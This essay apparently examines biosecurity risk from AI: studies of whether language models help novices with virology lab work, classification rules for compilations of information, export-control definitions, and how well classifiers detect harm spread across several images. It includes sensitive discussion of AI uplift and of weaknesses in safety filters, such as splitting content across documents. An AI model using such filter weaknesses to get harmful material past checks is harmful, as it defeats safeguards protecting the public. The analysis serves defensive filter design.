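*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that is difficult to write down. Scientists mostly associate the idea with the philosopher Michael Polanyi, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026). Biosecurity researchers disagree about how much it protects the world from biological weapons. If making these weapons depends on skills that people can learn only at a laboratory bench, published instructions are less dangerous than they look.

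Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that protocols for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, and that the difficulty lies in carrying them out. A protocol might include the instruction to "pipette gently" (move a small amount of liquid with care), but how gently depends on the liquid, the volume and the tool. Experienced biologists can judge a solution by its cloudiness or detect a contaminated culture by its smell. Her main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with about $1 billion and its own microbiologists, whose attempt to spread anthrax harmed nobody. A reader with laboratory experience replied that she was exaggerating somewhat, since basic coordination is enough for most solutions, and that the cult was unusually incompetent.

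Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that tacit knowledge isn't a reliable barrier. One of their cases is a Norwegian terrorist with no scientific training who taught himself difficult chemistry, largely from the internet. They use this and other cases to list what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can put each item into words. They also report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering a virus. That is good evidence about the models' advice, but nobody in those conversations had to do the lab work.

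A more useful approach is to ask which skills are hard to learn. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to run a whole protocol in order and on time takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, made by scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, from about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

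A few studies have tested beginners in a real laboratory. Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran one of these, a pilot in which ten employees attempted a harmless three-day task with bacteria. Five had only the internet, and five also had an AI model. Nine people got through the first day at the first attempt, four of those got through the second, and all four finished the third. Three of the four had the AI model, but ten people are far too few to show that it helped.

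*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger, randomised trial. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked alone on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half also had the best AI models of mid-2025. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. However, the AI group got slightly further at almost every stage, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

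These results give both sides some support. Experts had expected one of the core tasks, keeping human cells alive and uncontaminated, to be hard to learn without a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group and 69% of the AI group managed it. This counts against relying on novices' lack of skill as a safeguard. But only nine of the 153 people completed all three core tasks, as one would expect of a procedure in which every part has to go right.

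Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the AI group's notebooks and chat records to see where people had failed at another core task, assembling pieces of DNA. Of 77 participants, 60 requested materials, 33 used the right combination, 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly because the right materials were among those they had requested. Many of them had then combined the wrong ones, which became clear only from checking which materials they used together.

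If 56 novices had the right materials and 12 succeeded, about 21% managed the handwork. If only 29 had a workable plan, the share was up to 41%, because those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Much of what looked like a lack of hand skill was bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial's estimate of how much AI helps is therefore probably too low for current models.

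Models can also answer many questions about supposedly unwritten knowledge. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test with questions meant to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience. Every model tested scored above 63%, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, though none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. However, multiple-choice questions can only test knowledge that someone has written down.

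Some of what remains unwritten may eventually be written down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a study from outside biosecurity, found that models could work out the rules behind experts' decisions and express them as steps for novices. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that automated laboratories could let users skip some of the handwork. People still had to build and stock the laboratory he describes, however.

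Tacit knowledge looks like a real barrier, but a lower one than Olvera suggests, at least for basic skills. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls the evidence on AI's help with laboratory tasks mixed. The main doubt is about the rarer kinds of judgement, which neither the Los Alamos pilot nor the larger trial tested well.

Video still needs careful filtering when the barrier to carrying out a procedure is high. Olvera writes that biologists learn by watching others, so the more a procedure depends on tacit knowledge, the more a good recording could teach. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, but the trial didn't compare participants with and without YouTube. Video may also be less useful when it comes from a chatbot. At Los Alamos, early volunteers who tried an AI model with video and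 audio found it distracting and ended up using text. Its instructions also often included pressing red buttons that didn't exist.

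## Can unclassified parts make a classified whole?

US officials have disagreed since at least 1950 about whether harmless pieces of information can become a secret when combined. Current rules let officials classify a collection of unclassified items in some cases. Arvin Quist's *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), written for the Department of Energy when he was a classification officer at Oak Ridge, argues against this on the grounds that if a collection reveals a secret, at least one item in it should already have been protected. Developers who filter training data face a similar choice between removing a whole document and removing only the piece that makes it hazardous.

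### The rule on compilations

Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), sets three levels of secrecy. Officials mark information Confidential if they expect its release to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. They must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control.

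Under Section 1.7(e), officials may classify a *compilation* of individually unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship". That association must meet the usual standards for classification, and the separate items must not already reveal it. The order is still in force. In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system, cites it as the source of the current rules.

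Under ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), the regulation that puts the order into practice, officials mark every paragraph, table and graphic separately, and the document takes the highest level of any part. This works like pooling by the highest score, so without section 1.7(e), a document made up entirely of unclassified parts would always be unclassified. That section's compilation rule is an exception, and the regulation limits who can use it. Most officials can only apply classification decisions contained in existing guidance. If a compilation reveals something new, they have to refer it to an official with the authority to make original classification decisions.

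The argument for the compilation rule is that intelligence analysts do assemble secrets from scraps. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a US appeals court compared their work to building a mosaic from thousands of innocent-looking pieces. Protecting every piece would be expensive and would hide a lot of information people need for ordinary purposes. The rule lets officials protect the whole without protecting each part. Computer networks make the problem larger. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Chief of Naval Operations told Navy classifiers in 2008 to consider compilations because of the volume of data on the Navy's networks and websites. The Federation called the policy disputed and easy to misuse.

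The rule's supporters also answer the objection that an adversary could simply collect the pieces. Quist's later version of *Classification of Compilations of Information* describes a 1982 case in which a newspaper reporter asked the US Army for readiness ratings for all 168 of its major combat units. An Army regulation stated that the ratings for a single unit were unclassified. The trial court ordered the Army to release them all, reasoning that different people could ask for one unit each. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt early and refused. The appeals court relied on sworn statements from the Army's generals and accepted that the full list could be classified. So when one organisation holds all the pieces, it may be able to stop someone from collecting them.

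### Protecting a piece instead

Quist assumes the opposite, that nobody is protecting the individual pieces. An adversary can then make the same compilation, so classifying the government's copy costs money and protects nothing. He also worried that people would stop taking classification seriously if officials applied it to information they obviously couldn't protect. His view had support from a 1956 Pentagon committee of a former assistant defense secretary and four retired senior officers, which called classifying such compilations an "attempt to do the impossible".

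Quist's main argument rests on the *keystone principle*, a Department of Energy rule for nuclear secrets. Officials must not divide a secret so that all its parts, including the context, are unclassified. Quist compares the secret to a classified photograph cut up like a jigsaw puzzle. If every piece were unclassified, anyone could collect them and put the photograph back together, so at least one key piece has to be classified.

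Quist argues that a compilation should be unclassified if every part of it, including the context, really is unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance. When a compilation of supposedly unclassified items does reveal a secret, he concludes that someone probably misjudged one of them, and that the remedy is to classify that item.

But the keystone principle is an instruction to officials, and it doesn't imply that every secret has a part that looks secret. In the film-developing example, neither the bottle nor the timer showed by itself whether the developing instruction was correct, so an official who judged each picture by its content would find nothing to protect.

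Quist answers that officials should assume the reader is an expert who already knows everything the government has released on the subject, and ask what that reader could work out from one more item, rather than judge the item by its content alone. This handles the bottle and the timer, but oddly, whichever picture the government releases first is harmless and the other then has to be classified.

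The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Quist treats association separately from compilation and accepts that officials may classify an association. For instance, an ordinary component can become classified once someone links it to a secret project. Section 1.7(e) applies only when a compilation reveals an additional association or relationship, so it is narrower than some of the practices he criticised under an earlier order. The two sides still disagree about whether every item can stay unclassified when the combination is secret. The Army eventually used both remedies. Immediately after it first refused the reporter's request, it changed its regulation to make even a single unit's ratings Confidential.

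### Do zero damages add up to zero?

Quist supports his rule with arithmetic. He supposes that releasing a Confidential item does 1 unit of damage. Releasing an unclassified item does 0, since officials classify anything they expect to do damage. By this reasoning, releasing a compilation of unclassified items also does 0 damage, however many it contains.

This works only if damage is additive, meaning that the damage from releasing two items equals the sum of the damage from releasing each. A more general formula has an extra term:

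D(A and B) = D(A) + D(B) + I(A, B)

Here D is damage and I is the *interaction*, the extra damage that comes from having both items. Quist's sum leaves out I.

The interaction can be large. Suppose a safe contains $10,000, has a six-digit code and locks permanently after five wrong attempts. A thief who knows only the first three digits has 1,000 possibilities left, so five attempts give a 0.5% chance of success and an expected loss of $50. The same is true of a thief who knows only the last three. A thief who knows all six digits takes the full $10,000. The expected losses from the two halves add up to $100, so the other $9,900 is interaction. If the owner rounded each $50 risk to zero, the sum would be zero instead of $10,000.

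Quist could reply that this kind of interaction is an association, which he had already set aside. That would be consistent, but it would make his arithmetic a much weaker argument. The sum would show only that harmless items do no damage together if they don't interact, and people are usually arguing about whether they do interact. The proof that no sum of picture scores can tell a correct pairing from a wrong one also applies to damage scores.

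Scoring unclassified items as zero is also a problem, because they can carry a small risk. Under the current order, officials must leave information unclassified if they significantly doubt the need to classify it. If 500 unclassified items each carried a risk of 0.01 on Quist's scale, they would total 5 even without any interaction, which is five times the damage of a Confidential item.

For information that is already classified, Quist gave a Secret item a value of 100 and a Top Secret item 10,000, and suggested that 100 Confidential items could together deserve the Secret level. But he required the items to be different, because releasing 100 passwords to the same computer would do little more damage than releasing one. In the formula, the interaction between those passwords is negative. His rule doesn't similarly allow for positive interactions.

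He also admits in a footnote that the zero-sum argument may fail when officials weigh risks against benefits. Suppose ten documents each carry a risk of 1 and a benefit of 2, but all ten provide the same benefit. Any one is worth releasing, but together they carry a risk of 10 and still provide a benefit of only 2. Developers weigh risks and benefits in much the same way when deciding what to keep in a training set, so this exception could matter more for filters than it did for Quist.

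His practical argument doesn't need the arithmetic. It is still pointless to lock up a compilation if an adversary can easily make another.

### Association, quantity and the missile silos

The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear weapons programme, changed its view of combined information during the 1950s. In a 1950 letter, it told a contractor to give Top Secret protection to files of Secret documents if someone could combine them to calculate Top Secret information accurately. Quist considered this improper. By 1958, the commission's classification bulletin stated that "a compilation of unclassified information is unclassified".

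A 1959 bulletin, which Quist quotes at length, explains how harmless-looking data can reveal a secret through association or quantity. Some technical data are harmless until a reader learns which programme they belong to, so the commission told officials to classify whatever showed the connection. A single shipping record reveals very little, but enough of them reveal how much material a plant produces, so officials had to classify enough records that nobody could work out the plant's output from the rest.

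The guidance on quantity implies that if an adversary needs *k* of *n* records, officials must protect at least *n* − *k* + 1. Suppose a bakery with 365 daily delivery notes wants to hide how much flour it uses in a year. If a rival needed 300 notes to make a good estimate, the bakery would have to protect 66 and could leave 299 in the open. If the deliveries were all fairly similar, though, 30 notes might be enough, and the bakery would have to protect 336.

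The keystone principle is the special case in which the adversary needs every piece (*k* = *n*), so protecting a single piece is enough. A procedure with several necessary steps is therefore much easier to protect than a total that people can estimate from a sample.

It is also hard to decide how many unclassified items make a classified list. Quist cites a hypothetical case from a 1982 article, in which the location of one US missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. It is unclear whether a list of 23, 498 or 499 silos would be classified. He had the same complaint about guides that classified a "substantially complete" inventory of secure communications equipment, because one official might take that to mean 75% and another 99%. Picking a number is also a new classification decision, which most officials have no authority to make.

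The puzzle is a good objection to vague guidance, but it doesn't show that 500 silo locations are as harmless as one. Any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary, but so are speed limits, and they still work. An authorized official could set the limit at 50 silos and let everyone else apply it.

Splitting a list is harder to prevent. Two lists of 49 different silos would both pass, and a reader with both would have 98. Quist found the same flaw in his own rule that 100 Confidential items could add up to Secret. One report might contain 60 such items and another 50 different ones. Neither would reach the limit, but an employee cleared only for Confidential material could read both and end up with 110. He concluded that the rule was sound in theory but might be unworkable in general. A filter that counts suspicious pictures one document at a time can miss a split collection in the same way.

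### When the compiler adds something

Quist's rule covers only compilations to which the compiler has added no substantive information. A clerk could make a table of distances between cities from public road maps, or alphabetize a list of residents, without adding any. An expert does add information by choosing the reliable figures from a larger set for a technical handbook, or by assessing the evidence in a review article. Quist would let officials classify such works if the added judgement is secret, or if it becomes secret in combination with the rest.

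Expert selection can make instructions much more useful. Suppose twenty websites give different times for developing the same film, and an experienced photographer publishes the one that works. That time was already public, but readers no longer have to waste film testing the other nineteen.

The order of a list can also add information to the items in it. In a 1978 case, someone asked the National Security Council for the titles of policy memoranda it had issued since January 1969. The council had listed them by date. A federal court let it withhold the entire list, including the unclassified titles, but did not rule out a later request for those titles in scrambled order. Quist regards the dates as information that the compiler added.

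Quist doesn't count alphabetical order as an addition, apparently because a reader could recreate it from the items. Anyone can alphabetise a list of names, but nobody can reliably work out a memorandum's date from its title. The same test works for instructional photographs. The original order adds very little if readers can restore it after the pictures are shuffled, but if they can't, whoever arranged the pictures supplied part of the instructions.

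Quist is less convincing on compilations that need no expertise but take a huge amount of work. He considers an exception for them and rejects it, partly because US copyright and trade secret law mostly give no protection for effort alone. But those laws govern who may profit from information, which has little to do with how much a hostile state would gain from it. Quist himself accepts that a government may classify scientific data to make an adversary spend its own resources, but only if the data took scientific expertise to produce. He mentions a Manhattan Project guideline that used 15 person-years of work as a measure. It isn't clear why the expertise would matter to an adversary that saved 15 person-years either way.

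### Export rules that require six things together

US export controls come closer to the idea of procedural hazard because they cover practical know-how as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls on dual-use items. Its *Definitions of Terms*, as of August 11, 2026, defines "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, or for certain other activities such as installing or repairing it. The information can take the form of photographs, drawings or diagrams, and can include what someone learns by looking at the item.

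The Bureau of Industry and Security had first proposed the phrase "gleaned through visual inspection". One commenter objected that what a person gleans depends on ability, which nobody can know or measure. The bureau agreed and changed the word to "revealed", according to its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). An expert will still learn more than a beginner from the same photograph, even though the new word sounds more objective.

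In these rules, "use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing. The word "and" matters most for *deemed exports*, which occur when someone shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country. In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended changing "and" to "or", fearing that people from countries of concern could gain access to controlled technology under the existing rules.

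The bureau asked for public comments and received 311. Universities were especially worried that a foreign student might need a licence just to operate laboratory equipment. Some companies replied that the change would make little difference, because they already read the definition as "or". In the Federal Register (2006), the bureau announced that it would keep "and", so "use" technology requires a licence only if information on all six activities is present. It reasoned that someone who knew about all six could copy the equipment or improve its performance.

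Whether the rule joins the activities with "and" or "or" greatly changes how much it covers. Suppose information on each of the six activities appears independently in half of a laboratory's training packs. The rule would then cover 1.6% of the packs (0.5⁶) with "and" and 98.4% (1 − 0.5⁶) with "or".

The current definition still joins the six activities with "and", but a note below it lets an entry on the Commerce Control List, the bureau's list of controlled items, name one or more of them, in which case only those count. The bureau explained in 2016 that multiple entries join the activities with "or", and that many explicitly control installation technology. For some items, then, instructions for a single activity can be controlled.

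This makes sense because different harms require different combinations. The six-part test comes from a Cold War fear that Eastern Bloc countries would copy Western equipment. Someone who only wants to run a machine they already have may never need to refurbish it. The test is also easy to avoid. If an instructor explains only five of the six activities, the material isn't "use" technology, even if the student has learned everything that matters.

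The bureau also has a category, *build-to-print technology*, for cases where the recipient already has most of the skill. It covers information, such as engineering drawings, from which a capable manufacturer can make a part without further help and without learning how to design it. A single drawing can therefore count as controlled technology even though it would be useless to most people.

### What a data filter can borrow

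All of these rules depend on someone being able to control the information, but training data come largely from the public internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* explains that export controls generally do not cover published technology, except for some encryption software. The bureau kept this rule in 2016 even though a commenter called publication by internet posting a "loophole." Public availability also mattered in a 1987 appeals case. The court accepted in principle that the Pentagon could classify an index of research reports as a compilation, but it sent the case back, partly to find out how many of the entries were also in a catalogue available at a public library.

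By these standards there would be no reason to filter public web pages from a training set, because any adversary can already read them. But filtering makes it less likely that a model will learn the pieces, combine them and explain the result to someone who couldn't have done that alone. The benefit depends mostly on how much work the model would save, which is the consideration Quist rejected. It is probably small for a state weapons programme with its own specialists and larger for a novice.

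The keystone principle applies fairly well here, since it supports removing one hard-to-replace step from every copy of a procedure and keeping the harmless photographs. Even then, the protection fails if the model finds the missing step through a web search or if a user puts it in the prompt, as with O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. The guidance on quantity is harder to apply, because a developer would have to find and remove many scattered items to stop a model from estimating a total.

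Mistakes also have different consequences. When officials classify too much, the public loses access to the information, whereas a developer who deletes too much training data makes the model worse at legitimate work but leaves the originals available to everyone. That is a reason for filters to treat suspicious combinations more strictly than a secrecy system would, at least where the deleted material has little training value.

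The developer still has to know which piece is the key one. The Commerce Control List is public and can help identify equipment and activities of concern, but it doesn't list the details a would-be weapon maker lacks. Quist noted that the Energy Department guides containing the keystone principle were all classified or restricted to official use. A developer could ask experts to draw up a new list from public sources. Under Quist's distinction, that list would be a compilation with expert judgement added, and it could be more dangerous than most of the documents it was meant to filter.

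## How well do classifiers detect harm spread across several still images?

In the most direct public test, commercial image-moderation services caught between 10% and 30% of sets of pictures that are harmless separately but harmful together. Vision-language models that look at the whole set catch far more, up to 94%, but they also flag many harmless sets. In a training corpus where harmful sets are rare, almost everything deleted by a filter using these models would be harmless.

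### One picture and a few words

Research on this problem began with memes. In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) built a set of 10,000 memes to test whether classifiers could combine a picture with the words printed on it. In their mild example, the words "love the way you smell today" appear over a photograph of a skunk. The words and the picture are each harmless, but together they are an insult. The meme becomes a compliment if roses replace the skunk, and a neutral statement if the words are changed to a plain remark about how skunks smell.

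The team called these replacements *benign confounders* and had annotators make them for hateful memes wherever they could. Confounders make up 40% of the test set, which is half hateful and half harmless. The same picture or the same words can appear in both a hateful meme and a harmless one, so a classifier that uses only the picture or only the words has little information for telling them apart.

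| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Picture only | 52–53% |
| Words only | 63% |
| Average of the picture score and the word score | 63% |
| Best model that takes in both together | 69% |
| Trained human annotators | 85% |

Averaging the two scores, a form of pooling, did almost no better than using the words alone. The proof about bottles and timers doesn't apply here, because the skunk meme is a simple conjunction of certain words with a certain picture. A sum could detect that if the scores happened to be right, but in practice they weren't.

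Accuracy has since improved, though slowly. In Facebook's 2020 competition, *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (Velioglu and Rose, 2020) reported 76.5% and third place among 3,173 participants. *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech* (Zhong, 2020) reported 86.8% for a model combined with rules. That is higher than the annotators' accuracy, but the annotators had judged different memes from those in the competition. *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported 82.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task, compared with 65% for GPT-4o without such training. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported raising another model of that size from 63.4% to 83.5%.

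Some of this progress is probably specific to the benchmark. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) introduced 5,000 new memes made from 500 templates, changing only the targeted group within each template. GPT-5-mini scored 74% on the old test and 58% on the new one. An open model that the team trained on the old memes fell from 75% to 55%. Two-thirds of the new memes are hateful, so flagging every meme would score 67%. The models also tended to flag memes that argue against hatred, because these mention a group alongside hostile words.

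Bhaskar and colleagues partly reduced this weakness by using examples from only 50 of the templates, which raised versions of one open model to between 76% and 78% on memes from the other 450. General-purpose models may do reasonably well without such help. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, with 79% on a related set of 354 memes.

### Recognising a hazard but not using it

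A model could miss a combined hazard because it fails to recognise something in the picture, or because it recognises everything but doesn't make the connection. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, separated these causes with 60 pairs of images. The images in each pair differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light that is red in one of them, and come with the same harmless request. The team asked three open models whether each combination of image and request was safe, and also asked them a yes-or-no question about the changed detail, such as whether the light was red.

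The models judged 78 unsafe images to be safe, though they identified the detail correctly in 61 of those cases. Interventions in the models' internal computation showed that the information was lost between the image and the text that followed it. Strengthening that link let the models catch 32 of 59 hazards they had missed.

These results suggest that a sharper image recogniser would fix only a minority of the misses. In a separate set of 57 pairs, where the change was one word of the request, the models did nearly as well with a written caption as with the picture (42, 38 and 24 pairs correct, against 43, 39 and 28). A filter might therefore save computation by describing each picture once and judging the descriptions together as text. This would be riskier if the hazard lay in a small detail, which a caption could easily leave out.

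### Several pictures and no words

Instructions in pictures can be harder to judge than memes, because the relevant parts may be in different images with no sentence to connect them. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*. One of their examples consists of three pictures showing scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. Each is ordinary, but the set suggests an overdose.

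The team collected 1,434 harmful image sets in seven categories, including violence, self-harm, financial crime and regulated goods. For most of them, a language model proposed narrow topics within a category, wrote harmful scenes for each topic, and divided each scene into several picture descriptions, each harmless alone. Two image generators then turned the descriptions into pictures. The team also relabelled 640 sets from two existing tests of multi-image understanding, some of which were harmful.

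Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 checked whether the pictures in each set were harmless separately and harmful together. A set received an automatic label only if all three models agreed. They often disagreed, so the team recruited four PhD-level annotators, two of whom reviewed each set independently. The annotators looked at every picture alone before judging the whole set, and the team revised or dropped sets that stayed ambiguous. The same three models were later among the systems tested. They were unlikely to get wrong the labels that came from their own agreement, so their scores may be somewhat too high.

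Lv and colleagues matched the harmful sets with an equal number of harmless ones and kept 287 of each for testing. Commercial moderation services are designed for single images, and *LLaVAShield* (2025) reports that OpenAI's accepts only one per call. For these services, the team therefore joined the pictures in each set into one large image. They ran the other models on separate images and, for comparison, on joined ones.

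| System | Harmful sets caught, separate images | Harmless sets passed, separate images | Harmful sets caught, joined images | Harmless sets passed, joined images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | – | – | 16% | 97% |
| Baidu | – | – | 22% | 97% |
| Alibaba | – | – | 10% | 95% |
| Tencent | – | – | 30% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6% | 99% | 9% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 94% | 59% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 81% | 71% | 90% |
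| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 67% | 64% | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45% | 96% | 40% | 99% |
| MiShield-8B | 92% | 90% | 70% | 97% |

The team made its own model, MiShield, by training Qwen3-VL-8B further. Llama Guard 4, Meta's specialised safety model, caught under 6% of harmful sets even with separate images. So a model built for moderation can do much worse than a general one.

Joining the pictures into one image made most of the stronger models perform worse, perhaps because each picture becomes smaller or the borders between them are less clear. But joining can't fully explain the commercial services' poor results, because GPT-5.4 caught 59% of the harmful sets from the same joined images, while OpenAI's moderation service caught 16%.

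Recall is misleading by itself. When the images were separate, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest recall but also passed the fewest harmless sets. When the images were joined, it was much more permissive, although its overall accuracy fell only from 81% to 78%, so most of the change was in how readily it called a set harmful.

The 67% figure may also make Claude's false-positive rate look higher than it was. It means that 94 of the 287 harmless sets did not receive the correct verdict, but the 85% precision that Lv and colleagues report for the same run implies only 47 false alarms. The other 47 sets may have produced no usable verdict, for instance because the model refused to answer. In that case, Claude's false-positive rate would be 16% rather than 33%.

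### Entities, relations, verdict

MiShield learned from written analyses as well as from labels. For each set of pictures in the training data, a more capable model listed three to five *entities* in each picture, such as objects, people and gestures, then described how entities in different pictures related to one another, and finally explained what the whole set implied. The team had these analyses compressed into three sentences, one for each step, leaving out anything that didn't bear on safety. It then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 2,294 sets, half of them harmful, to write the three sentences followed by the verdict.

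Training raised accuracy from 71% to 91%. Recall doubled, but the share of harmless sets correctly passed fell from 96% to 90%. The training also worked on other models, with InternVL3-8B improving from 79% to 86% and a Qwen model half the size reaching 88%. On harm categories held out of training, MiShield judged 87% of sets correctly, against 85% for GPT-5.4. This result is encouraging for anyone who can't or shouldn't collect thousands of examples of the real hazard.

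Lv and colleagues tested which sentence mattered by leaving out one at a time, a method called *ablation*. Accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.0% without the entities, to 90.1% without the relations, and to 90.4% without the explanation. Although the harm consists of relations, leaving them out may have had less effect because a model can still learn to connect the pictures without writing the connection down, whereas it can't connect objects it has failed to identify.

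The differences are also small. The drop from omitting relations is six of the 574 test sets. It is also unclear which model the team used. The team's description names the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the full version's score in the comparison matches the 8-billion-parameter model's. Elsewhere, the smaller model scored 87.6% with all three sentences, which is below every shortened version. If the shortened versions did use the smaller model, the ablation would suggest that leaving out a sentence helps.

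The team also didn't report a model trained on verdicts alone, so it isn't clear how much the written analysis contributed. On Hateful Memes, Xu and colleagues found that training their 7-billion-parameter model to explain before judging lowered its score to 72.0%, from 75.6% when it was trained only to judge. They got better results by teaching background knowledge first and the verdict in a separate stage. The safest conclusion is that a small model can learn to judge sets of pictures from about two thousand examples, but that the best way to train it is still unsettled.

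In *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 2,676 multi-image cases. They found that models with stronger multi-image reasoning could be more vulnerable to harmful requests.

### When a model connects too much

A system that looks for connections between images will sometimes find ones that don't exist. MiShield interpreted a harmless set showing a meat market and anatomical models of hearts as the sale of human organs. In another, it mistook green cast objects in a straw-lined crate for landmines. GPT-5.4 interpreted tickets, cash and handwritten records as an illegal deal, although the label describes hobbyists trading collectibles.

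The opposite error, judging harmful images to be harmless, also occurs. MiShield interpreted pictures of tablets, a plastic bag, a digital scale and a heap of coloured pieces as someone packing sweets, but they were labelled as showing drugs. Both interpretations fit most of the pictures, and a model that always chooses the innocent one will miss real cases.

Some of the labels are also debatable. The annotators labeled the meat market with anatomical hearts harmless but a butcher's counter with men examining mannequins harmful, and it's hard to state a rule that separates the two. In a later check of 200 test sets, human annotators agreed with MiShield's verdict 88% of the time, so some of the disagreement may be about the policy rather than the pictures.

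Over-flagging is likely to get worse as documents get longer. A set of *n* pictures contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that any two unrelated pictures have a 1% chance of looking suspicious together, independently of the others:

| Pictures | Pairs | Chance of at least one suspicious pair |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6% |
| 10 | 45 | 36% |
| 20 | 190 | 85% |
| 40 | 780 | 99.96% |

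Pairs of pictures in a real document aren't independent, and a sensible filter would require more than one suspicious pair. Still, the examples in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* have only a handful of pictures each, while an illustrated manual may have dozens. A filter that flagged a document whenever any two of its pictures seemed sinister together would flag nearly every long one. It would need a stricter test, such as whether the pictures fit into one coherent process.

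### How far the results carry over to weapons manuals

None of the seven categories covers making weapons. "Regulated goods" includes weapons, but only as objects that someone has, hides or sells. MiShield did relatively well in this category, which Lv and colleagues attribute to visible evidence such as weapon-like objects. Images of a hazardous procedure often lack such evidence. In the film-developing example, the three liquids look the same, and a viewer needs a caption or a table to tell them apart.

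The harm in these sets is also mostly a story that the viewer infers. Pills, an empty bottle and a man lying down suggest the same story in any order, and the viewer doesn't need to know any quantities to infer it. A model could therefore score well on this test while ignoring order, and the study doesn't report results for shuffled pictures.

Most of the harmful sets are computer-generated in a consistent style, whereas the team describes the harmless ones only as collected and then verified. If more of the harmless sets were real photographs, MiShield could have learned to recognise generated pictures instead of harm. Its 78% and 83% accuracy on two outside collections of single images is evidence against it having learned only that, but neither collection tests combinations of images. Newer models have also replaced the three leading ones in the comparison, so the older models' scores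 are best read as a lower limit on what is possible now.

### One harmful set in 10,000

By Bayes' rule, a classifier that does well on a balanced test can still be wrong in most of its flags when harmful sets are rare, as with the pictures of centrifuges. Suppose a corpus contains a million sets of pictures, of which 100 are harmful. At its measured error rates, MiShield would catch 92 of the harmful sets and flag about 97,600 harmless ones, so about 0.09% of its flags would be correct.

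Choosing another system from the table makes little difference. GPT-5.4 with separate images would reach 0.12%, and MiShield with joined images 0.22%. The untrained Qwen model with joined images would do best at about 0.4%, but it would miss 60 of the 100 harmful sets, and its low false-positive rate is based on only three errors.

MiShield's flags would be right more often on a social network than in a general training corpus. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human reviewers judged 2.7% of randomly chosen Bluesky posts to be unsafe. At that base rate, about one in five of MiShield's flags would be right, a proportion human moderators could work with. Weapons instructions are surely much rarer in a general training corpus than unsafe posts are on Bluesky.

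A developer could still delete everything that MiShield flags. That would remove almost 10% of the sets, not much more than the share of text that O'Brien and colleagues removed with no clear loss of general ability. But the deleted pictures would disproportionately be ones that look suspicious together, probably those of laboratory benches, workshops and medical teaching material. A useful model should know about these subjects.

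It would be better to run MiShield only on material that a less compute-intensive filter has already singled out. Suppose a text filter passes on 95% of the harmful sets and 1% of the harmless ones. MiShield would then receive 95 harmful and about 10,000 harmless sets, catch 87 of the former and flag about 980 of the latter. Its precision would rise to 8%. This estimate is optimistic because the harmless material that a text filter flags would, like the centrifuge pictures, be harder to judge than average.

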